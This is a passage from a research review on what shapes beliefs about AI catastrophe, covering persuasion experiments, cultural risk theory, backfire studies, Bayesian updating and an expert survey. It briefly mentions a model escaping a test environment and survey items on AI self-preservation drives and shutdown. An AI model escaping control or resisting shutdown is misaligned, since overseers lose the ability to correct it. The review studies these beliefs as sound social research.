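The AI's advantage appears to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its persuasiveness fell to the level of coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

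The limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't be sure that the number of claims made the difference, although it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that convinces a particular person. In both cases people would be responding to content. Or they might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, as Petty and Cacioppo's readers apparently did in 1984, when nine weak arguments persuaded them more than three did.

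Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. People who know a subject might do better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, examined how exposure to different safety arguments shifts their views.

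### What carries over to AI catastrophe

Neither set of experiments was about AI catastrophe. Participants in the conspiracy study chose theories they were unsure about, and many people are probably just as unsure about AI. A fluent speaker could therefore move their stated probability of catastrophe a long way in either direction. The methods would work equally well for believers and sceptics. Using only accurate examples, a believer could list 30 alarming incidents and leave out how artificial the tests were, and a sceptic could list 30 failed predictions about technology and leave out the ones that came true.

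Correcting such an argument would be harder than correcting a claim about chemtrails. A fact-checker can establish whether a model escaped from a test environment, but not whether its successors will disempower humanity. The successful corrections in the conspiracy study are therefore encouraging for correcting the debate's factual premises, but much less so for correcting the forecasts people draw from those premises.

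The size of the effects may not carry over either. People in these studies had long conversations in which the AI could answer their particular doubts, whereas the AI Impacts texts were fixed and only a few lines long. That may be part of why belief moved by about 12 points with the conversations and one point with the texts, although the subjects and questions also differed. The larger effects can also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

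Because the number of claims matters, a researcher testing style has to count the claims in both versions of an essay and make them match. A vivid version usually has more examples than a plain one, and each example adds claims. If the vivid version frightens readers more, the extra claims could be the reason.

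## Which worldviews go with fear of AI catastrophe?

Hardly any studies have measured both people's worldview and their belief in AI catastrophe, so the link between the two is mostly guesswork. Researchers know more about who worries about AI in general and about other global dangers. People who expect the world to end soon, or who think humans will cause its end, tend to take global dangers more seriously. Politics, gender and income are weak predictors of concern.

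### Ways of life

The best-known theory in this area is the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published in 1982. They argued that people fear dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society, and play down dangers whose remedies would threaten it. Their four ways of life depend on how far rules and ranks constrain people, and on how closely people belong to a group:

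| | Weak group ties | Strong group ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rules and ranks** | Fatalism | Hierarchy |
| **Few rules and ranks** | Individualism | Egalitarianism |

An individualist who values free markets has a motive to doubt warnings about pollution, because the obvious remedy is regulation. An egalitarian has a motive to accept these warnings, because they count against powerful companies. A fatalist may agree that the danger is real but see no point in worrying about it.

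The legal scholar Dan Kahan turned the theory into two survey scales, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian, with no separate scale for fatalism. Each respondent gets a score on both, so a person can be an egalitarian individualist, for example.

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and "techno-skepticism", which includes discomfort with new technology and cynicism about the people developing it. All four helped to explain people's attitudes to using and regulating AI in areas such as policing, medical diagnosis and weapons. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites this research as evidence that individualists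 are more positive about AI. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and attitudes to uses such as medical diagnosis are weak evidence of beliefs about human extinction.

Cultural theory makes no obvious prediction about who will fear AI catastrophe. An egalitarian might fear a technology that gives a few companies enormous power, or might dismiss talk of extinction as those companies' attempt to distract from discrimination. An individualist might doubt the danger because the remedy is regulation, or might be horrified that machines could run people's lives. If the theory can explain either result after the fact, then neither result does much to support it. A fair test would need a preregistered prediction.

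### Beliefs about the end of the world

A more direct approach is to ask people how they think the world will end. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, developed a questionnaire for this in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. In their preregistered main study, they surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

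According to *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026), 28.9 per cent of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Many of them probably didn't mean human extinction. Billet told DW (*American apocalypse*, 2026) that some people imagine civilisation collapsing or becoming a utopia, while others imagine the whole planet being destroyed. When participants in an earlier study were asked specifically about human extinction, only 3.1 per cent expected it within 100 years.

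The questionnaire covers five separate beliefs. In the main study, Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five types of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much harm from it they would tolerate and whether they would support drastic action. The drastic actions were spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

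| Belief about the end of the world | What went with a higher score |
|---|---|
| Closeness: it will happen soon | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for drastic action |
| Human cause: people will bring it about | Seeing the risk as more severe; more support for drastic action |
| Divine cause: God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Less support for drastic action |
| Personal control: I can influence it | More support for drastic action |
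| Emotional tone: it will turn out to be good | More tolerance of the risk; more support for drastic action |

The result for closeness contradicts the stereotype that believers sit back and wait for the end. The result for emotional tone is stranger, since people who welcome the end have little reason to prevent it. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers were puzzled too. One possible explanation is that the list of drastic actions included overthrowing the present order. Somebody who hopes for a new order after the apocalypse might support that for its own sake, whether or not it reduced the risk.

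StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16 per cent in how much risk they would tolerate. These beliefs were among the strongest predictors in the study, which also measured politics, cultural worldviews and personal experience of the risks. Still, knowing a participant's end-of-world beliefs would reduce the typical error in guessing their severity ratings by only about 8 per cent (the square root of 0.85 is 0.92).

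The combined results for the five types of risk may not apply to AI. Participants were divided among the types, so only about 280 would have answered about technology, and that category combined AI with disinformation. Someone could call the risk severe while thinking mainly of fake videos. The pattern may also differ from one danger to another. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, partly because some young evangelicals see the apocalypse as a chance of renewal. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* points out that the researchers tested the link with risk only in the United States, although Canadians think about the end of the world in similar ways.

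### Who worries about AI?

Most research on politics, religion and income has measured worry about AI in general, which is a poor guide to belief in catastrophe. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (reported by GZERO Media, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of those people were thinking of extinction.

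In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction from any cause, not just AI. The median answer for roughly the next century was 5 per cent in two small American samples and 15 per cent in a Chinese one. Participants in one of the American samples ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

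Coleman and colleagues expected lower estimates in China, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology. The Chinese median was higher, but the difference between the countries could have been due to chance. This is a reason to be careful about guessing what people believe from a broad description of their culture.

**Politics.** Party loyalty is a weak predictor of whether Americans worry about AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their answers to Pew Research Center survey questions on matters such as bias, privacy and job losses. They found political differences that partly cancelled out. The odds of being in the most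 alarmed group rather than the largest, moderately worried one were 20 per cent higher for Republicans than for Democrats. But with party held constant, those odds were 10 per cent lower for each step towards the conservative end of the ideology scale.

The direction of the political difference also varies between studies. The 2025 review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found little research on the subject, but cites a 2020 study in which liberals were more positive about AI than conservatives. In YouGov's later poll on AI ending humanity, liberals were more worried than conservatives by 17 points. Public opinion may have changed, or liberals may be both more willing to use AI and more afraid of where it leads.

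In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested one explanation for why AI hasn't divided voters more sharply. In late 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition, so there was plenty of demand for political action that a party could exploit.

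The pessimistic statement raised the share wanting intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who were initially positive about the technology, and the optimistic one on people who were initially negative. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties look for issues that divide voters, and so have little to gain from campaigning on AI. They found similar results in all three countries, despite their different institutions.

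The explanation is plausible for jobs, but it may not hold for catastrophe. The statements came from fictitious politicians, so the experiment couldn't test how voters would react to hearing the leader of a party they hate take one side. It also took place almost two years before the warnings of September 2026. An issue can start to divide people once the parties pick sides.

**Religion.** In the end-of-world study, evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to believe that the end of the world would have a divine cause. Non-religious people tended not to, but were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause a catastrophe. If these beliefs affect opinions of AI, religion might influence what people want done about the danger more than whether they believe in it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on a related question, found that more religious members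 of the public were more in favour of banning AI systems with subjective experience, while more religious AI researchers were more in favour of governments encouraging such systems. We don't know religion's average effect on fear of AI, and the average would be too simple a summary anyway, because the effect seems to vary between groups.

**Trust.** *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) lists general trust in science, having used a chatbot, and preferring precaution to unrestricted innovation among the main factors associated with Americans' concern about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public often has only low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to manage AI well.

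Distrust could increase or reduce fear of catastrophe. Someone who distrusts AI companies may think them reckless enough to build a machine they can't control, or may think their warnings are advertising. Researchers therefore need to ask what people trust an institution to do, such as tell the truth or prevent accidents. The Wisconsin survey found that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If the public comes to see warnings about AI as coming from scientists, the two parties could also come to differ in how much they fear AI.

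**Gender, income, race and age.** In Rafe and colleagues' analysis, men had about twice the odds women had of being in the least worried group rather than the largest group. Men therefore seem less worried about AI than women, although the survey did not ask about catastrophe. People with higher incomes had slightly lower odds of being in the least worried group. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to be in the most alarmed group, and people over 65 were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be at either extreme.

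Even with education and region added, all these characteristics together predicted little. The model had a pseudo-R² of 0.025, where 0 means the characteristics don't help at all and 1 means they predict everyone's group perfectly. Personal characteristics were also weak predictors in the end-of-world study. Political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, and gender explained less than 2 per cent.

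### Why a correlation doesn't show that worldview is the cause

Suppose a survey finds that people who think the end of the world is near are more afraid of AI. Their worldview may have caused the fear, but something else could have caused both. Imagine that half the population follows news of disasters closely. Of these people, 60 per cent think the end is near and 60 per cent fear AI. In the other half, both figures are 20 per cent, and within each half the two are unrelated. Across the whole population, 50 per cent of those who think the end is near would fear AI, compared with 33 per cent of everyone else. In this example, persuading someone that the end was not near would not change their fear of AI.

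Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Petrova reports that Billet and colleagues adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, and the links remained. These four traits are therefore unlikely to explain the links fully, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

A habit of choosing strong survey answers can also be a shared cause. Rafe and colleagues found that the people most alarmed about AI also thought that speeding, drink-driving and phone use at the wheel were worse problems in their communities. They interpret this as support for cultural theory, which expects fears of different dangers to go together. But their survey had no worldview scale, and some people may choose "extremely concerned" or "major problem" whatever the question is about.

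Fear of AI may also affect people's worldviews. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed in their statistical model that cultural values affect opinions of AI but not the reverse. They argued that AI was unlikely to be prominent enough in public debate to change anyone's basic values. That was a reasonable assumption in 2021, but it is less safe now that millions of people have heard AI researchers say that humanity may have only a few years left. Someone who finds the warnings convincing might start to distrust technology, favour stricter regulation and tell a pollster that the end of the world is close.

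Questions about end-of-world beliefs and questions about AI risk can partly measure the same thing. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years will rate AI as a severe risk and should, to be consistent, also say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. A correlation between these answers would then reflect consistency and wouldn't explain why people fear AI. Techno-scepticism scales have the same weakness, since AI is one of the new technologies people think of when they answer. Kahan's scales are better in this respect, because a question about whether government interferes too much in people's lives doesn't mention the danger.

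*Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?* (Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder, 2024) combined 2019 survey answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries with each country's score for "uncertainty avoidance", or how far its culture treats the unknown as threatening. People in high-scoring countries were more likely to worry that nobody would be accountable when AI went wrong. But everyone in a country received the same score (93 in Poland, 23 in Denmark), so the result doesn't show that a Pole who dislikes uncertainty worries more than one who enjoys it. With only ten countries, the result could also be due to other differences between them, such as their laws or newspapers.

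### An attempt to change people's worldviews

The obvious way to test whether worldviews cause fear is to change the worldviews of randomly chosen people and see whether their fears change too. Lord (2018) attempted this in Britain in a Cardiff University doctoral thesis, *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. Lord first developed new scales of hierarchy and individualism, because the American ones worked less well outside the United States. In a nationally representative survey of 1,533 people, the new scales predicted which risks people feared, broadly in line with cultural theory.

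The experiment, with 594 people, relied on terror management theory, which holds that people cling more tightly to cultural values when reminded that they will die. Lord exposed one group to egalitarian ideas along with a reminder of death, hoping to make them more egalitarian. All participants then completed the worldview scales and rated various risks.

The two groups did not differ in hierarchy, individualism or fear of the risks. Because the experiment did not change people's worldviews, it could not test whether worldviews affect fear. The result does suggest that a short exercise is too weak to shift beliefs people have held for years, which is roughly what we should expect if worldviews are as lasting as the theory says.

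Lord's method would be especially awkward for AI catastrophe because a reminder of death might make people more afraid of extinction without changing their worldview. Both groups would therefore need the reminder, and only one would also read the egalitarian ideas. Those ideas would have to avoid mentioning technology or powerful companies, or they would amount to an argument about AI.

A more practical study would follow the same people for several years and repeatedly measure their worldview and their stated probability of catastrophe. If egalitarians and individualists began with similar probabilities and later diverged, their difference in worldview would have come first. That would be evidence against the idea that beliefs about catastrophe shape worldview. It would not rule out shared causes, because the two groups might have been reading different news all along.

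## Do people with different worldviews respond differently to the same argument?

People with opposing worldviews usually shift their views in the same direction when they read the same argument, though one group may shift more. Their responses can differ much more when they know who is making the argument. This evidence comes from subjects such as tax, guns and nanotechnology, because nobody seems to have published a test of whether worldview changes how people respond to an argument about AI catastrophe.

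### Two accounts of the same disagreement

According to Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, people judge evidence partly by whether its conclusion suits the outlook they share with their group. If an essay on AI catastrophe suits one reader's outlook and threatens another's, the first reader will accept it readily, the second will look hard for flaws, and they will disagree more than they did before.

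In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues instead that people who start from very different positions respond to information in the same direction and by similar, usually small, amounts. A newspaper article might shift opinion by about five percentage points among both people who like its conclusion and people who don't. Both groups end up slightly nearer the article's view but about as far apart as before. If so, lasting disagreement doesn't show that anyone is closed-minded.

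Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested the first account on a subject that most Americans knew little about. Of their 1,862 participants, about 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph about its possible benefits and another about its possible risks. Everyone then compared the benefits with the risks on a four-point scale, on which a higher score is more favourable:

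| Worldview | Definition only | Benefits and risks as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |

The overall averages were almost identical, at 2.66 and 2.65, but they hid an effect of the information, which had moved individualists and communitarians apart. This result is statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it counts only differences in the predicted direction. The split between hierarchical and egalitarian participants passed only a looser threshold.

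Everyone in the second group read both sides, so this experiment doesn't show that anyone resisted an argument. Suppose the paragraph on benefits raised individualists' scores by 0.20 and communitarians' by 0.10, and the paragraph on risks lowered individualists' scores by 0.09 and communitarians' by 0.26. Each paragraph would then have moved both groups in the direction it argued for, and the totals would match those in the table. To test for resistance, researchers have to present one side at a time.

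Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned some participants to read an article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax of 14.5 per cent, and others to read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. In an online sample of 860 people, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, although the increase among Democrats could be due to chance. Ten days later, 80 per cent of the effect remained among the online Republicans and 58 per cent among the online Democrats.

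Both parties therefore moved towards Paul's position, but in the online sample Republicans moved twice as far. Coppock accepts that information doesn't affect everyone in exactly the same way, and puts more weight on the weaker claim that it doesn't push some people the opposite way. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), the political scientist John Sides asked whether "parallel" is still the right word if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. If each party always moved twice as far as its opponents towards arguments it liked, the two would slowly grow further apart, even if both read an equal mix of articles from each side and nobody rejected any of them.

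### When readers know who is speaking

Coppock also excludes what he calls group cues, which are messages about which groups hold which positions. In a second nanotechnology experiment, these turned out to matter more than the arguments. Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, showed about 800 people a case for suspending development until researchers understood the risks better, and a case for carrying on. They randomly attributed the two cases to fictional policy experts, whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *People Before Profit!*

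When an egalitarian expert argued for suspending development and a hierarchical expert argued for continuing it, egalitarian and hierarchical participants disagreed more than people who had read the same arguments without names. When the experts swapped sides, egalitarian participants became more favourable to development than hierarchical ones. When participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, the gap between the groups almost disappeared.

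The same study gives some reason to doubt that worldview has much influence by itself. When no experts were named, individualists and communitarians again moved apart. But once Braman and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, including people's general fear of environmental risks, neither worldview scale significantly predicted concern about nanotechnology. That adjustment may hide some of worldview's influence, since worldview could be one reason people fear environmental risks.

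Both accounts could therefore be right, but in different situations. Individualists and communitarians might respond similarly to an anonymous essay on AI catastrophe, but disagree about it once a politician whom only one side likes has endorsed it.

### Does contrary evidence backfire?

The most extreme prediction of identity-protective cognition is backfire, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more strongly. Two studies made the idea famous. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, and both supporters and opponents reported that their views had become more extreme. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that the weapons had been found.

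Later researchers have mostly failed to find backfire. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found that none reliably caused backfire. Poynter (2016) reported that at an earlier stage, when the work covered 36 issues, only the correction about Iraqi weapons had backfired, and a simpler wording of it did not. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives (Mind Hacks, *the backfire effect is elusive*, 2018).

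The 1979 study also had a weak design, because all the students saw mixed evidence and there was no comparison group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated it with random assignment. Each participant read two research reports, each finding that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect. Belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale among participants whose reports both found a reduction than among those whose reports both found an increase. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

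Support for the death penalty itself moved less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to the paper's *Errata*. Opponents seem to have accepted the evidence without changing their minds about the death penalty, perhaps because they object to it whether or not it deters crime. Someone could likewise raise their stated probability of AI catastrophe and still oppose a pause in development.

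Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three subjects, 23 of their 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. Views moved little in either direction in the gun-control experiment, which took place shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. The estimates are group averages, so a few individuals may still have moved against the evidence.

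Backfire is rare, but its absence doesn't refute identity-protective cognition. Andrew Little, another of Coppock's critics, argues that motives will often weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it. A third critic, Jamie Druckman, points out that Coppock neither measured people's motives nor tried to change them. Researchers still disagree about whether people give unwelcome evidence less weight than they should, which is much harder to measure than backfire.

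### Updating in odds

Two people can give an argument the same weight and still change their stated probabilities by very different amounts. This is easiest to see in odds, which are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 30 per cent is odds of 30 to 70, or 3 to 7.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simple in this form. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose several readers agree that the evidence in an essay is three times as probable in a world heading for AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each of them should triple their odds:

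| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 3% | 2 |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 9 to 7 | 56% | 26 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 6 |

The reader who started at 1 per cent seems less responsive than the one who started at 30 because their estimate moved by fewer percentage points, but both multiplied their odds by the same factor. Equal shifts in percentage points can also mislead. Going from 1 to 6 per cent multiplies the odds by more than six, while going from 30 to 35 per cent multiplies them by about 1.3.

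Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a given number adds the same amount to their logarithm wherever a person starts. Tripling the odds, for example, adds about 1.1 to the natural log odds. If worldview doesn't affect how people weigh an essay, the average change in log odds should be about the same for each worldview, even if the groups began far apart.

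### What bias would look like

A smaller change in log odds isn't enough to show bias, because some people are slow to change their minds about anything. Bias means responding more to welcome arguments than to unwelcome ones. Researchers therefore need to test an argument for catastrophe and an argument against it. Imagine that the first should triple a reader's odds and the second should divide them by three. Readers who start at 30 per cent might end up here:

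| Type of reader | After the argument for catastrophe | After the argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both full weight | 56% | 13% |
| Slow to accept either | 39% | 22% |
| Discounts the argument for | 39% | 13% |
| Discounts the argument against | 56% | 22% |
| Backfires on the argument for | 26% | 13% |

Nobody knows how much an argument should change people's minds, but comparing people with different worldviews avoids this problem. If the sceptical essay is better, it should have more effect on everyone. If individualists respond more to the sceptical essay and communitarians more to the frightening one, quality alone can't explain the pattern.

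Even that pattern might come from differences in trust. Coppock gives the example of climate sceptics who think there is a 1 per cent chance that climate change is real. They also think there is a 99 per cent chance that scientists would report warming if it were happening, and a 98 per cent chance that they would report it if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, a report of warming should raise the sceptics' estimate only from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, so they can look closed-minded even though they are updating correctly.

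A warning from an AI company raises the same difficulty. Suppose two readers both start out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. One thinks the company would be 60 per cent likely to issue the warning if the danger were real and 20 per cent likely if it weren't, and so moves to 25 per cent. The other thinks the warning is mostly advertising, puts those figures at 60 and 55 per cent, and moves to about 11 per cent. A third reader might reason that a company with a truly dangerous product would keep quiet, and so become less worried, which would look like backfire.

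Readers can obey the formula and still start from unreasonable assumptions. Coppock notes that this is true of a conspiracy theorist who treats footage of a rocket launch as further proof that NASA faked the moon landings. Distrust of a source can come from a person's worldview or from a company's record of misleading the public. Measuring only how much people's beliefs changed doesn't show whether a reader dislikes the conclusion or has good reason to doubt the source.

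### What the AI studies can and can't show

The Harvard and 2016 studies compared people by how familiar they were with the arguments, not by worldview, but they still illustrate how hard it is to interpret a difference between groups.

At Harvard, newcomers' estimates rose most, by 12 points, compared with 3 points among people who knew a great deal. Different starting estimates don't easily explain this, because *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant link between familiarity and people's estimates beforehand. If everyone had started at 50 per cent, the newcomers' odds would have been multiplied by about 1.6 and the other group's by about 1.1. The difference may not be bias either, since someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't count it again.

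But if the arguments had persuaded well-informed people when they first heard them, we might expect them to have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps the arguments hadn't persuaded them, or the effect had faded. Or perhaps newcomers willing to spend an evening on a talk about extinction were already unusually worried. The study can't show which explanation is right.

The 2016 participants who knew only a little about AI shifted slightly more than average, perhaps by chance. Slate Star Codex reports that people who knew less about AI thought it less important (a correlation of 0.47), so they may have had more room to rise on a scale that stopped at 10. This can't be checked by converting the changes into odds, because a rating of concern isn't a probability.

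Familiarity may also be a proxy for another trait. Among the people who read only a definition in the first nanotechnology experiment, 81 per cent of those familiar with the subject thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about gun ownership and mad cow disease. Reading about nanotechnology is very unlikely to explain that, so they were probably less anxious to begin with.

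The closest evidence on AI is Battiston and colleagues' experiment on automation and jobs, in which political statements brought people's opinions closer together. This counts against polarisation, although people who were already pessimistic may have had little room to become more pessimistic.

### How to test worldview as a moderator

Worldview is a moderator if the size of an argument's effect depends on it. To test this, researchers should measure worldview before anyone reads about AI, preferably in a separate session a week or two earlier. A measurement taken afterwards might reflect the essay's influence, and questions asked just before the essay might remind people which side they are on. Guess and Coppock recorded their participants' opinions in an earlier session, which also helps with a problem raised by Braman and colleagues, that people asked the same question immediately before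 and after a text may change their answer just to seem open-minded.

The first session should also ask participants what probability they assign to AI catastrophe, how familiar they are with the subject and how much they trust various sources. Mixing in questions about other topics would make the purpose less obvious.

In the second session, the researchers randomly assign each participant to read an argument for belief in AI catastrophe, an argument against it or a placebo text. They also randomly attribute each argument to an expert who shares the reader's values or to one who doesn't. Before the study, they should test on other people whether each expert gives the intended impression, as Braman and colleagues did. If the experts are fictional, the researchers should tell participants so at the end.

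Alternatively, researchers can leave the essay unattributed and vary the value frame. The opening might present AI catastrophe as a threat to personal freedom for individualists, and as a result of unaccountable corporate power for egalitarians. *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) similarly kept the scientific information about climate change fixed while varying its cultural meaning, and found that mentioning geoengineering as a possible remedy reduced polarisation. But a value frame gives readers a new consideration as well as a new tone, so the essay's premises and evidence must stay the same after the opening.

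Afterwards, participants should say whether they believed the essay's factual claims. Diana Mutz, another of Coppock's critics, complains that survey experiments rarely check this. If communitarians didn't believe that a reported incident happened, their small response reflects distrust of the report. If they believed it and still didn't change their minds, they may have thought it irrelevant or resisted the conclusion.

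For each argument, the main analysis can then use a simple equation:

change in log odds = a + b × essay + c × individualism + d × essay × individualism

Here "essay" is 1 for people who read the argument and 0 for those who read the placebo text, and "individualism" is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The moderator effect is d. Suppose b is 1.1 and d is −0.4 for the argument that catastrophe is likely. The essay then triples the odds of belief for a person of average individualism, but only doubles them for someone one standard deviation above average. It would lower the odds only for people more than 2.75 standard deviations above average, who are very rare. Repeating the analysis for each author shows whether d shrinks or changes sign when readers share the author's values.

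Researchers should also report the results in percentage points, because log odds magnify tiny changes near zero. Going from 1 to 2 per cent counts about the same as going from 50 to 67, although the first may only mean that someone rounded differently. Answers of exactly 0 or 100 per cent have no log odds, so researchers must decide in advance how to treat them. If worldview appears to matter in percentage points but not in log odds, different starting positions are a likely explanation.

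They should also preregister the worldview scale, the predicted direction and the analysis. If they test ten independent characteristics at the 5 per cent level and there are no real differences, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look like a significant moderator. Backfire research shows the danger, because reports of worldview backfire have come from subgroups that differed between studies. A test of d also needs far more participants than a test of the essay's average effect.

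Even a good result would be partly correlational, because the researchers randomise the essay and its author but not the reader's worldview. Lord tried to change people's worldviews at random and couldn't. If individualists respond less to an essay, the reason may be their worldview, but it may also be their income, their knowledge of software or having heard the argument before. Researchers who have measured these characteristics can allow for them by testing whether they also change the essay's effect. Researchers can be more confident about the effect of the author. If individualists believe an argument from one expert and reject the same text from another, the change of expert caused the difference, whatever made those readers individualists.

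## Why do experts who know the arguments still disagree?

Experts who understand each other's arguments about AI catastrophe can still disagree more than a hundredfold about how likely it is. Some sceptics have never come across the arguments, but this seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement. When a research institute paid sceptics and believers to argue for eight weeks, both groups expected very powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would become dangerous and how much to trust theoretical reasoning about something that has never happened.

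### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports Severin Field's survey of what AI experts knew about AI safety and what they believed. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than one in ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

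The answers tended to follow one of two outlooks. People who regarded AI as a controllable tool said that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who regarded it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

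| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

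The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for instance), so they probably come from only seven people. The two outlooks are also tendencies rather than separate camps. Across the sample, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

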